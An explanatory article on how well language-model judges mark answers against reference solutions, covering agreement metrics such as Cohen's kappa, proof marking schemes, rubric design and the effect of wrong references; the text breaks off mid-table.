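# The validity of learned judges that compare model answers with reference solutions

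## What it means to judge an answer against a reference solution

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Simple code can mark an answer that is a letter or a number, but marking a sentence or an explanation requires some understanding of what it means. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used another model, called a judge, to do this. The judge receives the question, the answer under evaluation (the candidate answer) and often a reference solution, which is an answer, usually written by a human expert, that the benchmark's makers take to be correct. It then returns a mark. Models are ranked by their average marks, so marking errors can distort the rankings.

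### One question and three answers

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) discusses the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", for which the benchmark's reference is "Peking". Suppose three models answer it. One paraphrases the reference. Another gives a fluent but wrong answer, "Nanking", which is a different city. The third answers "Jicheng", a much older name for Beijing, which is also right.

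| Candidate answer | Exact match | Word overlap | What a good judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It used to be called Peking" | wrong | 0.29 | correct |
| "Beijing was previously known as Nanking" | wrong | 0 | incorrect |
| "Jicheng" | wrong | 0 | correct, if it can connect the two names |

Exact matching checks whether two strings are identical, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It marks all three answers wrong. Word overlap is usually measured by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate). One of the paraphrase's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. The other two answers both score zero, even though one is correct and the other is wrong.

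A judge that compares meaning should handle the first two easily. "Jicheng" is harder because it is correct but does not match the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues report that the automatic methods of the time failed on it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of sets. The reference is one member of the set of correct answers, and the evaluator wants to know whether the candidate is also in that set. Whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference is a narrower question, and the two questions coincide only when all correct answers are equivalent.

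Word overlap can also give a wrong answer a high score. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a trivia question about the five Tudor monarchs, with the reference "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". An answer that replaces Henry VIII with James I is wrong, but nine of its eleven words still match, for an F1 of 0.82. GPT-4 Turbo, given the reference as a judge, caught 98% of errors of this kind. It caught only about a third of vague answers such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which the human markers counted as wrong.

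Length also affects word-overlap scores, since every extra word lowers precision. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that average F1 rose from 18.7% to 52.9% when only the instruction on how to phrase answers changed and the model stayed the same.

### Verdicts, scores and preferences

A judge's output takes one of three basic forms: a verdict of correct or incorrect, a graded score (say, from 1 to 10), or a preference between two answers, with ties allowed. Verdicts and graded scores come from single-answer scoring, where the judge looks at one candidate at a time, while preferences come from pairwise comparison. A reference can accompany any of the three forms, and *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), treats it as an optional input, separate from the choice of output.

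Li and colleagues warn against treating scores, preferences and rankings as interchangeable, even though two scores imply a preference and enough preferences imply a ranking. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A result obtained with one form therefore may not hold for another.

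### From counting words to prompting models

Early automatic metrics, such as BLEU (2002) for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference. Later metrics used small neural networks instead. BEM (2022), for example, is a classifier trained on pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not. Large language models could then mark answers from a written instruction, without special training for the task.

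Kamalloo and colleagues marked answers to the same 301 questions using exact matching, word overlap (F1), BEM, a prompted model and human markers, so their results also summarize the history of the field. They tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, once with no worked examples in its prompt and once with 64. The figures are percentages.

| Way of marking | InstructGPT, no examples | InstructGPT, 64 examples |
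|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 27.5 | 50.5 |
| Trained metric (BEM) | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| Prompted model (InstructGPT) | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 |

Exact matching missed most of the correct answers. The two newer methods, a trained metric and a prompted model, came far closer to the human figures, but both rated InstructGPT lower with examples than without, whereas people rated it higher. Without examples, InstructGPT wrote long answers that often contained invented detail. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers with unsupported content, of which the InstructGPT judge accepted 30 and the GPT-4 judge accepted 9.

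Judges have improved a great deal since. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues reported that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, given the reference, marked competition mathematics almost exactly as a rule-based checker did. But older methods are still in use. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers, published between 2020 and March 2026, on how well language models signal their own uncertainty. To decide which answers were correct, 39% of the papers used a language-model judge, 28% used word overlap and 21% used exact or near-exact matching (some used several methods). In Ilia and Aziz's own tests, exact matching was among the worst methods, but word overlap with a very low pass mark was among the better ones on short trivia answers.

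### What the MT-Bench result showed

The best-known evidence for prompted judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six chatbots answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper described this as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans, and judges came into wide use afterwards.

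That 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict flipped when the two answers swapped places, which the study counted as ties. These exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With those comparisons included, GPT-4 agreed with people only 66% of the time, which is still about as often as people agreed with each other (63%). Random voting would give 33%.

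Agreement also varied widely around the average. It was close to 100% for pairs of models far apart in quality but fell to about 70% for pairs close together. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, to GPT-4, so some of the comparisons were easy. For someone choosing between two models of nearly equal strength, the 70% figure is the relevant one.

The votes recorded which answer people preferred, and most of the questions had no reference solution. GPT-4's agreement with these votes therefore doesn't establish that it agrees with people about which answers are correct. If people and GPT-4 both like confident, well-organized answers, they will agree on some that are wrong.

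### Consistent and wrong

In measurement theory, reliability is the extent to which a judge gives the same result when the measurement is repeated, and validity is the extent to which that result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. The difference matters in practice because averaging over many runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

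A judge can be perfectly reliable without measuring correctness. For example, a judge that accepts every answer of more than fifty words and rejects the rest returns the same verdicts every time it is run, but those verdicts don't depend on whether the answers are correct.

Real judges can come close to this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them. Of those it re-ran, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1. But over comparisons shown in both orders, it picked one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. On JudgeBench, a test whose pairs have an objectively better answer, it chose correctly in 64.5% of cases, while random guessing would get 50%. Its high repeatability is also less impressive than it looks, because the tests ran at temperature 0,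 a setting at which a model always picks its most probable output.

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this evidence can be no better than the human judgments behind it. Human judgments vary, so a judge's measured agreement depends on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%.

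### Two kinds of error, and why raw agreement misleads

When the judge returns a verdict and the truth is known, every case falls into one of four cells. Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a lenient judge marks the answers like this:

| | Truly correct (900) | Truly wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 891 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 9 | 30 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 891 of 900, or 99%. Specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Raw agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the truth, here 921 of 1,000, or 92.1%.

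Raw agreement can favor the worse judge when most answers are correct, because there are few wrong answers to miss. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a lenient judge accepts 99% of the correct answers but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones. Its raw agreement is 92.1%, barely above the 90% that a program would reach by accepting every answer. A second judge, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, also has a raw agreement of 90%, although it catches three times as many wrong answers as the lenient judge. On a harder benchmark, where the model gets only half the questions right, the lenient judge drops to 64.5% and the second judge stays at 90%.

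Thakur and colleagues found judges with more than 90% raw agreement whose overall scores for a model still differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The judge with 90% raw agreement missed 36 violations, while the one with 85% missed only 20 but raised more false alarms.

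Cohen's kappa is the common remedy. It asks how much of the agreement goes beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sides assigned labels independently, each at its usual rate. The lenient judge accepts 96.1% of answers and 90% are correct, so pₑ is 0.961 × 0.9 + 0.039 × 0.1, or about 0.87, and kappa is 0.40. Kappa is 0.59 for the second judge and zero for the program that accepts everything. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) roughly classes values above 0.8 as strong and values above 0.6 as moderate, but notes that opinions differ.

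The lenient judge's numbers are plausible. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two current judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A, agreed on 90.7% of outcomes. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 84%, so their kappa was 0.40.

Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench had kappas near 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but most of it probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out and their kappa appears to count. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. GPT-4's original 66% agreement, which includes ties, gives 0.49.

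Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of correct and incorrect answers. The second judge's kappa is 0.59 when 90% of answers are correct and 0.80 when half are, though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures because kappa can look poor when one label dominates, even if the judges nearly always match. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. They would instead average sensitivity and specificity, which gives the lenient judge 64.5% and the second judge 90%, whatever the mix.

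All of these figures can be calculated from the four counts in the table, but getting those counts requires checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. In Ilia and Aziz's survey, 61 papers used automatic marking, and 14 of those compared the automatic marks with human ones.

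## How a judge scores one answer against a reference

The simplest task for a judge is to check a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built for this task at Google DeepMind, gives its prompt and compares its verdicts with human ones. The paper's benchmark, IMO-AnswerBench, has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for high-school students. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, working from written instructions alone.

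### From prompt to verdict

The judge receives the problem, the candidate's full solution, the reference answer and a set of marking rules. Under these rules it must ignore the reasoning, mark only the final answer and give no partial credit. It then works through four steps:

1. It restates the reference answer.
2. It extracts the final answer from the candidate's solution. If it finds no clear final answer, it marks the solution incorrect.
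3. It checks whether the two answers are mathematically equivalent. It has to try to prove that they are the same before it may conclude that they differ.
4. It returns "Correct" or "Incorrect" in a fixed format that a program can read.

Only the third step needs a language model. If the reference is "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" and the candidate writes "all real numbers except −4", the answers describe the same set, but a program that compares formulas can't parse the candidate's wording.

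The judge made nine errors on 800 solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It accepted 517 of the 525 correct answers and rejected 274 of the 275 wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.6%.

This accuracy comes partly from the questions, which Luong and colleagues rewrote to make the answers easy to check. One original problem asked for all integers with a certain property, and its answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such integers lie between 2 and 2000, and the answer is 1009. The near-perfect figures therefore apply to questions with one short answer, not to questions with several correct answers, like the one about Beijing's former name.

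The testing firm Artificial Analysis currently uses the same procedure. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an "equality checker" judge that marks answers to the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, one of the nine tests in the firm's main index. In another of the firm's tests, a numerical check can override the judge.

### Marking a proof out of seven

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. In one problem that Luong and colleagues used, the task is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. o3 assumed that the function was a straight line, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. That is right, so a judge that checks only final answers would mark it correct. But o3 never ruled out functions that aren't straight lines, so its proof would earn few points or none at a competition.

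Competitions such as the IMO mark proofs from 0 to 7. A reference solution shows one way to reach 7, but it doesn't show how much an incomplete attempt is worth. For that, markers use a rubric, which mathematicians call a marking scheme. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example for a 2025 problem about polynomials from the US olympiad:

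- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for a counting argument showing that two related polynomials lack the same term
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

The scheme also gives at most 3 points to a proof that stops after the counting argument, at most 5 to one with a flaw in the last step, and none to a list of relevant theorems. The judge therefore has to decide how serious each error is, as well as add up the points for each step.

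Ma and colleagues used such schemes to build ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts then marked the proofs, using the schemes as a guide but giving credit for valid approaches the schemes did not cover. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

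Ma and colleagues used these marks as the standard and varied what they gave the judge. The table shows the results for o3, the most accurate of the six judges they tried.

| Material given to the judge | Average error (points) | Average over-scoring (points) | Marks within one point of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor scheme | 1.68 | 0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 | 65.3% |
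| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference alone reduced the average error only from 2.84 to 2.74 points, while the scheme alone reduced it to 1.30. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and the other five judges did slightly worse. The reference was still useful, since Gemini wrote the schemes from it.

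Without either document, o3 over-scored weak proofs (expert marks of 0 to 2) by about 1.7 points on average. It scored strong proofs (expert marks of 5 to 7) 0.8 points lower than the same judge did with both documents. It seems to have had trouble telling how far a proof had progressed, and its marks shifted toward the middle. A benchmark marked this way would overrate weak models and understate the lead of strong ones.

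Ma and colleagues also tested o3 with two marking schemes that the experts had not used, one from the model that wrote the original scheme and one from a different model, and it was less accurate with both. The same partial result can earn different marks under two sensible schemes, so a mark of 3 out of 7 depends partly on the scheme. The errors in the table are close to a best case because the judge and the experts used the same scheme.

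How strictly to apply the scheme depends on the judge. o3 did best when it could credit alternative approaches (an average error of 0.96, against 1.10 under strict instructions), but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it had to follow the scheme literally (1.23, against 1.34). Taking the median of five o3 runs reduced the average error slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93, which suggests that most of the error recurs from run to run. Ma and colleagues read a sample of the remaining failures and found that the judge over-scored proofs that mirrored the rubric's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when central claims were false. It under-scored others by penalizing one flaw twice or demanding needless detail.

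### Good rankings from unreliable marks

Luong and colleagues built a second judge, ProofAutoGrader, for proofs. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines for that problem. The model can give a proof one of four marks: 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect). The test set, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems.

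Across 14 public models, the judge's average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems from Google's preparation for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

These figures compare whole models, and each model's score is an average over 30 proofs. Suppose that the judge missed the expert's mark on every proof by 3 points, up or down at random (ignoring the ends of the scale). Most of these errors would cancel in the average, leaving a typical error of 3/√30, or 0.55 points, which is 7.8% of the maximum. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the basic problems ran from 11.9% to 89.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points. The expected correlation would be

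23.4 / √(23.4² + 7.8²) ≈ 0.95

So a judge that never gave the right mark to a single proof could come close to the observed 0.96.

ProofAutoGrader is better than this imaginary judge, but it makes many errors on single proofs. Luong and colleagues cross-tabulated its marks with the experts' for all 840 solutions (14 models and 60 problems). It most often confused "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 and 1 on its scale. One such error changes a model's score on 30 problems by 1 point out of 210, or about half a percentage point. These errors therefore hardly affect the ranking, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular proof makes progress.

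Correlation also doesn't measure general leniency, since adding a point to every mark would leave it unchanged. Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to over-score.

The lower correlation for the internal systems probably reflects a narrower range of ability, because these systems came from one development effort. If the judge's errors stayed the same size, a 30% narrower spread in ability would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.93 to 0.87. The 0.87 is the better guide for developers who compare successive versions of a model, since those versions also span a narrow range of ability.

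Two of the published failures illustrate errors that average scores don't show. In one, the judge accepted a step that combined two inequalities invalidly, in a proof the expert scored 0. In the other, a model took a different approach from the reference, and its key lemma lacked one easily supplied condition. The expert gave this proof 6, but the judge called the argument "fundamentally flawed" and gave it 0. Errors like the second may not cancel out in the average, since they would lower the scores of any model that often finds unusual proofs.

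Luong and colleagues also tested judges on 1,000 single proofs, divided roughly equally among the four grades. The best judge, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. These judges had no reference or guidelines, so their low accuracy reflects missing information as well as the lack of averaging. *RefGrader*, which also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad proofs, found a similar weakness. In a single pass, the model reliably flagged incorrect proofs but had trouble calibrating partial credit. Luong and colleagues advise human checks wherever the mark on an individual proof matters.

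### One rubric or many criteria

An evaluator can give the judge a whole rubric and ask for one mark, or split the rubric into separate checks and combine the results. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared the two approaches using five judges and found that giving the judge the whole rubric usually worked better.

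For school essays and replies to harmful requests, Dev and colleagues had a model break the expert rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, and they tuned the weights on synthetic examples. For biology questions, experts had already written a checklist of up to 22 items, and the judge answered yes or no for each item in a separate call. The table gives the average error for two of the judges as a percentage of the scale.

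| Task | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

Splitting the rubric into a checklist worked worst on the harmful requests, where experts had only decided whether the model complied. On the biology questions, it helped the three smaller judges, but the two larger ones did slightly worse, within the margin of error. On a fourth task, in which models ordered DNA through a supplier's software, checklists increased the error for all five judges. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using the whole rubric by default.

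The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. It has 200 professional tasks, such as using maps and property records to work out which council buildings in a city suit rooftop solar panels. Experts wrote 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for the finished files, about 71 per task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the files, runs code on them and gives a verdict on each criterion. In a check on 50 tasks, it disagreed with the majority of three experts on only 3.8% of criteria. It passed something the experts failed in 2.4% of cases and did the reverse in 1.4%.

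The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Each criterion in the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark gives the expected value or property and any tolerance, so it works as a small reference answer. The judge doesn't need the task's input files, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts. RAND's essay judges had no reference solution, and a criterion such as argument quality leaves much more room for disagreement.

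The studies also differ in what they compare. Dev and colleagues compared the judge's final mark with an expert's mark for the whole essay. An expert who marks by overall impression doesn't add up six subscores, so the judge's total can differ from the expert's mark even when every subscore is defensible. Singh and colleagues compared verdicts on single criteria. They also report a correlation of 0.966 between the judge's and the experts' scores for whole tasks, but both sides used the same criteria and weights. Neither figure shows whether the total matches a client's view of the work.

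Dev and colleagues also used older judges, none of them reasoning models, while GPT-6 Luna is a late-2026 model with tools. Luna reads all the criteria in one session, so its low error rate is not evidence for judging each criterion in a separate call. This evidence suggests that criteria are worth writing when they are specific enough that two experts would nearly always reach the same verdict.

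### From criterion verdicts to one score

Once the judge has ruled on every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Singh and colleagues use a weighted average:

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight, from 1 to 5, that an expert gave the criterion. The main alternative is the all-pass rule, which counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

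The choice between averaging the criteria and requiring an answer to meet all of them can reverse a ranking. Suppose that each task has 13 criteria. Model A always meets 12 of them, while model B meets all 13 on half of the tasks and only 9 on the rest. Model A has the higher average, 92% to 85%, but under the all-pass rule it scores 0% and model B scores 50%. The all-pass score is more informative if one missed criterion makes the work unusable, but it is needlessly harsh if the criteria include minor points of formatting.

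Judge errors also matter more under the all-pass rule. GPT-6 Luna wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass all 71 criteria only 22% of the time (0.979⁷¹), though its weighted average would still be about 98%. Singh and colleagues reject the all-pass rule for this reason, among others. With 13 criteria and the same error rate, a perfect answer would pass 76% of the time, which is tolerable if the evaluator corrects for it. These percentages are rough because real errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria.

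Benchmarks differ in how they combine criteria. Artificial Analysis applies the all-pass rule to GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents with about 13 criteria per task. For AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, it uses the share of criteria passed as one part of a combined rating. Neither test gives partial credit on a single criterion. Other benchmarks let a few criteria override the rest. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, a code change that fails any "blocking" check scores zero. Similarly, the limits in olympiad marking schemes stop a proof from earning points for routine steps after its main argument has failed.

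### How many grades a judge can use

A judge asked to give a mark from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 100 may not be able to tell that many levels apart. In ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of questions about meetings, GPT-4 gave marks from 1 to 10, but when compared with human scores, these marks formed only three groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites this result and therefore uses a scale from 0 to 2 for its own judge.

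Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, varied the number of labels their judge could choose from. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked students' short answers to science questions, given the question, a reference answer and a rubric. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Some decline is inevitable because more labels leave more ways to be wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. Because the five labels include categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" and don't form a scale from bad to good, the experiment is better evidence about fine distinctions in general than about whether a judge can tell a 6 from a 7.

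Marking proofs on a coarse scale loses little precision, because most Olympiad solutions get either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7 marks out of 7. Luong and colleagues calculate that, on their set of 1,000 proofs, a perfect marker restricted to ProofAutoGrader's four marks would differ from the experts by an average of 3.9% of the scale.

Coarse marks make it harder to pick the best of several answers, because a judge can't rank answers that it gave the same mark. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to choose one proof per problem. Experts gave an average of 4.14 points to the proofs chosen by a judge that marked from 0 to 7, and 2.48 to those chosen by a judge that only said correct or incorrect. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. The scale may not explain the whole gap, because the better judge also had a marking scheme and took the median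 of five runs.

The right number of grades therefore depends on how people will use the marks. A fine scale does little harm when people average marks over many answers or use them to choose among several, even if neighboring grades are mostly noise. Someone reading a single mark should be more careful, because the difference between a 7 and an 8 meant very little on ELITR-Bench. Adding up simple verdicts is another way to get a fine scale. The judge in the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark marks each criterion only pass or fail, but each task has about 71 criteria, so one verdict typically moves a task's score by one to two percentage points.

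## What the reference adds, and what happens when it is wrong

A judge without a reference solution has to work out whether an answer is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question. With a reference, it only has to compare two texts, which is usually much easier. This advantage depends on the judge using the reference, the reference being right, and the candidate answer resembling it closely enough to compare.

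### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the benefit of a reference on questions about business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of annual accounts. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three expert marks. A response with any wrong part counted as wrong.

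Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a human-written one. Since the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows how well GPT-4o, the best of the six at answering the finance questions, agreed with the experts, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

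| Task for GPT-4o | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, questions it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single answers, questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, questions it had got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer. Giving it its own answer as a reference did not help, because that answer was wrong and made correct responses look like errors. A human reference removed most of the problem. In the single-answer rows, kappa with a human reference is higher for the questions GPT-4o got wrong than for those it got right, but this may only reflect kappa's sensitivity to the mix of correct and wrong answers.

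A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B marked the same responses more accurately than the much larger GPT-4o did without them.

The correctness of the reference mattered more than who had written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 when given no reference. Experts can therefore check machine-written references instead of writing their own, which should take less time. This only works if some model can answer the question correctly, so the hardest questions may still need human-written references.

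All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models could answer many more of these questions, but the same limit still appears on harder tasks. *AgentJudgeBench*, published in August 2026, has 3,808 tasks in which a model must call a series of software tools, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones. On hard tasks, all six judges, whatever their size, leveled off at 77% to 82% accuracy when they weren't given the correct solution. As the tasks got harder, accuracy fell 1.5 times faster without the solution than with it.

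### Judges that override the reference

A judge may ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones in four sets of short factual questions. Each of 13 judges was given a true and a false answer to every question, once with the true reference and once with the false one. Its task was to mark each answer against the reference provided, so with the false reference it should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

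There were two main kinds of false reference. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the actor Bing Russell replaced the tiger Shere Khan as the answer to who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a believable error written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" in a question about what makes up Iceland.

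Random swaps lowered scores the most on SciQ, a set of science questions. All four judges in the table scored above 92% there with the true references.

| Judge | Accuracy with false reference | Accepts the false answer, which matches the reference | Accepts the true answer, which contradicts the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
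| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The judges failed in different ways. Qwen usually accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both the true answers and the answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with the reference and with the model's own knowledge.

Further tests support the explanation that the judge's stored knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. It fell more when the false name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one, and less for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker expectations.

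Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how much false references reduced accuracy, averaged over the four question sets.

| Prompt | Random swap (points lost) | Plausible swap (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reason step by step | 39.3 | 7.6 |
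| Reason step by step, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Directly telling the judge to rely on the reference removed about a third of the loss from random swaps. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps but increased the loss from random swaps on three of the four question sets. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the reasoning contained an explicit argument against the reference. For the Mowgli question, the judge wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

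Refusing to follow the reference looks mainly like a weakness of older models and of models without reasoning training. The paper describes it as a fundamental limitation that greater capability doesn't remove, but its own results suggest otherwise, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points as a judge. Size alone didn't help, as Qwen 2.5 lost 42 points on SciQ at 7B and 58 at 72B. But the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost only 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.

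Random swaps also exaggerate the practical risk, because real reference errors are rarely as absurd as "Bing Russell". With plausible swaps, no judge lost more than 22 points. GPT-5 followed the reference almost perfectly, but this has a drawback, since it accepted almost every absurd answer when the reference was equally absurd.

### References that are wrong

Errors in real references are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references that GPT-4 had written for their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They corrected these before using them.

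They also measured how much harm such errors can do. They had people edit good references to make the final answer wrong without changing the style, and the judges' average kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.21, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. Using a reference from a different question did not cause this harm (kappa was 0.50), presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant. Judges occasionally detected the error in an edited reference and marked the response correctly anyway. More often, when they accepted a response that contradicted the reference, they had made a simple mistake, such as stating that the two agreed.

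Machine translation has good records of how often human references contain errors. In WMT, an annual translation competition, annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in the human reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these results. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference ranked first for any of the three pairs. The reference came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth. Over the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments (usually a sentence or a short passage) had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors were minor matters of style.

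Kim and colleagues then corrupted good references in seven ways and rescored the same translations. The table shows how often the corruption raised a translation's score. chrF is an older metric that counts shared sequences of characters. XCOMET and MetricX are trained models, so they count as judges.

| Corruption of the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
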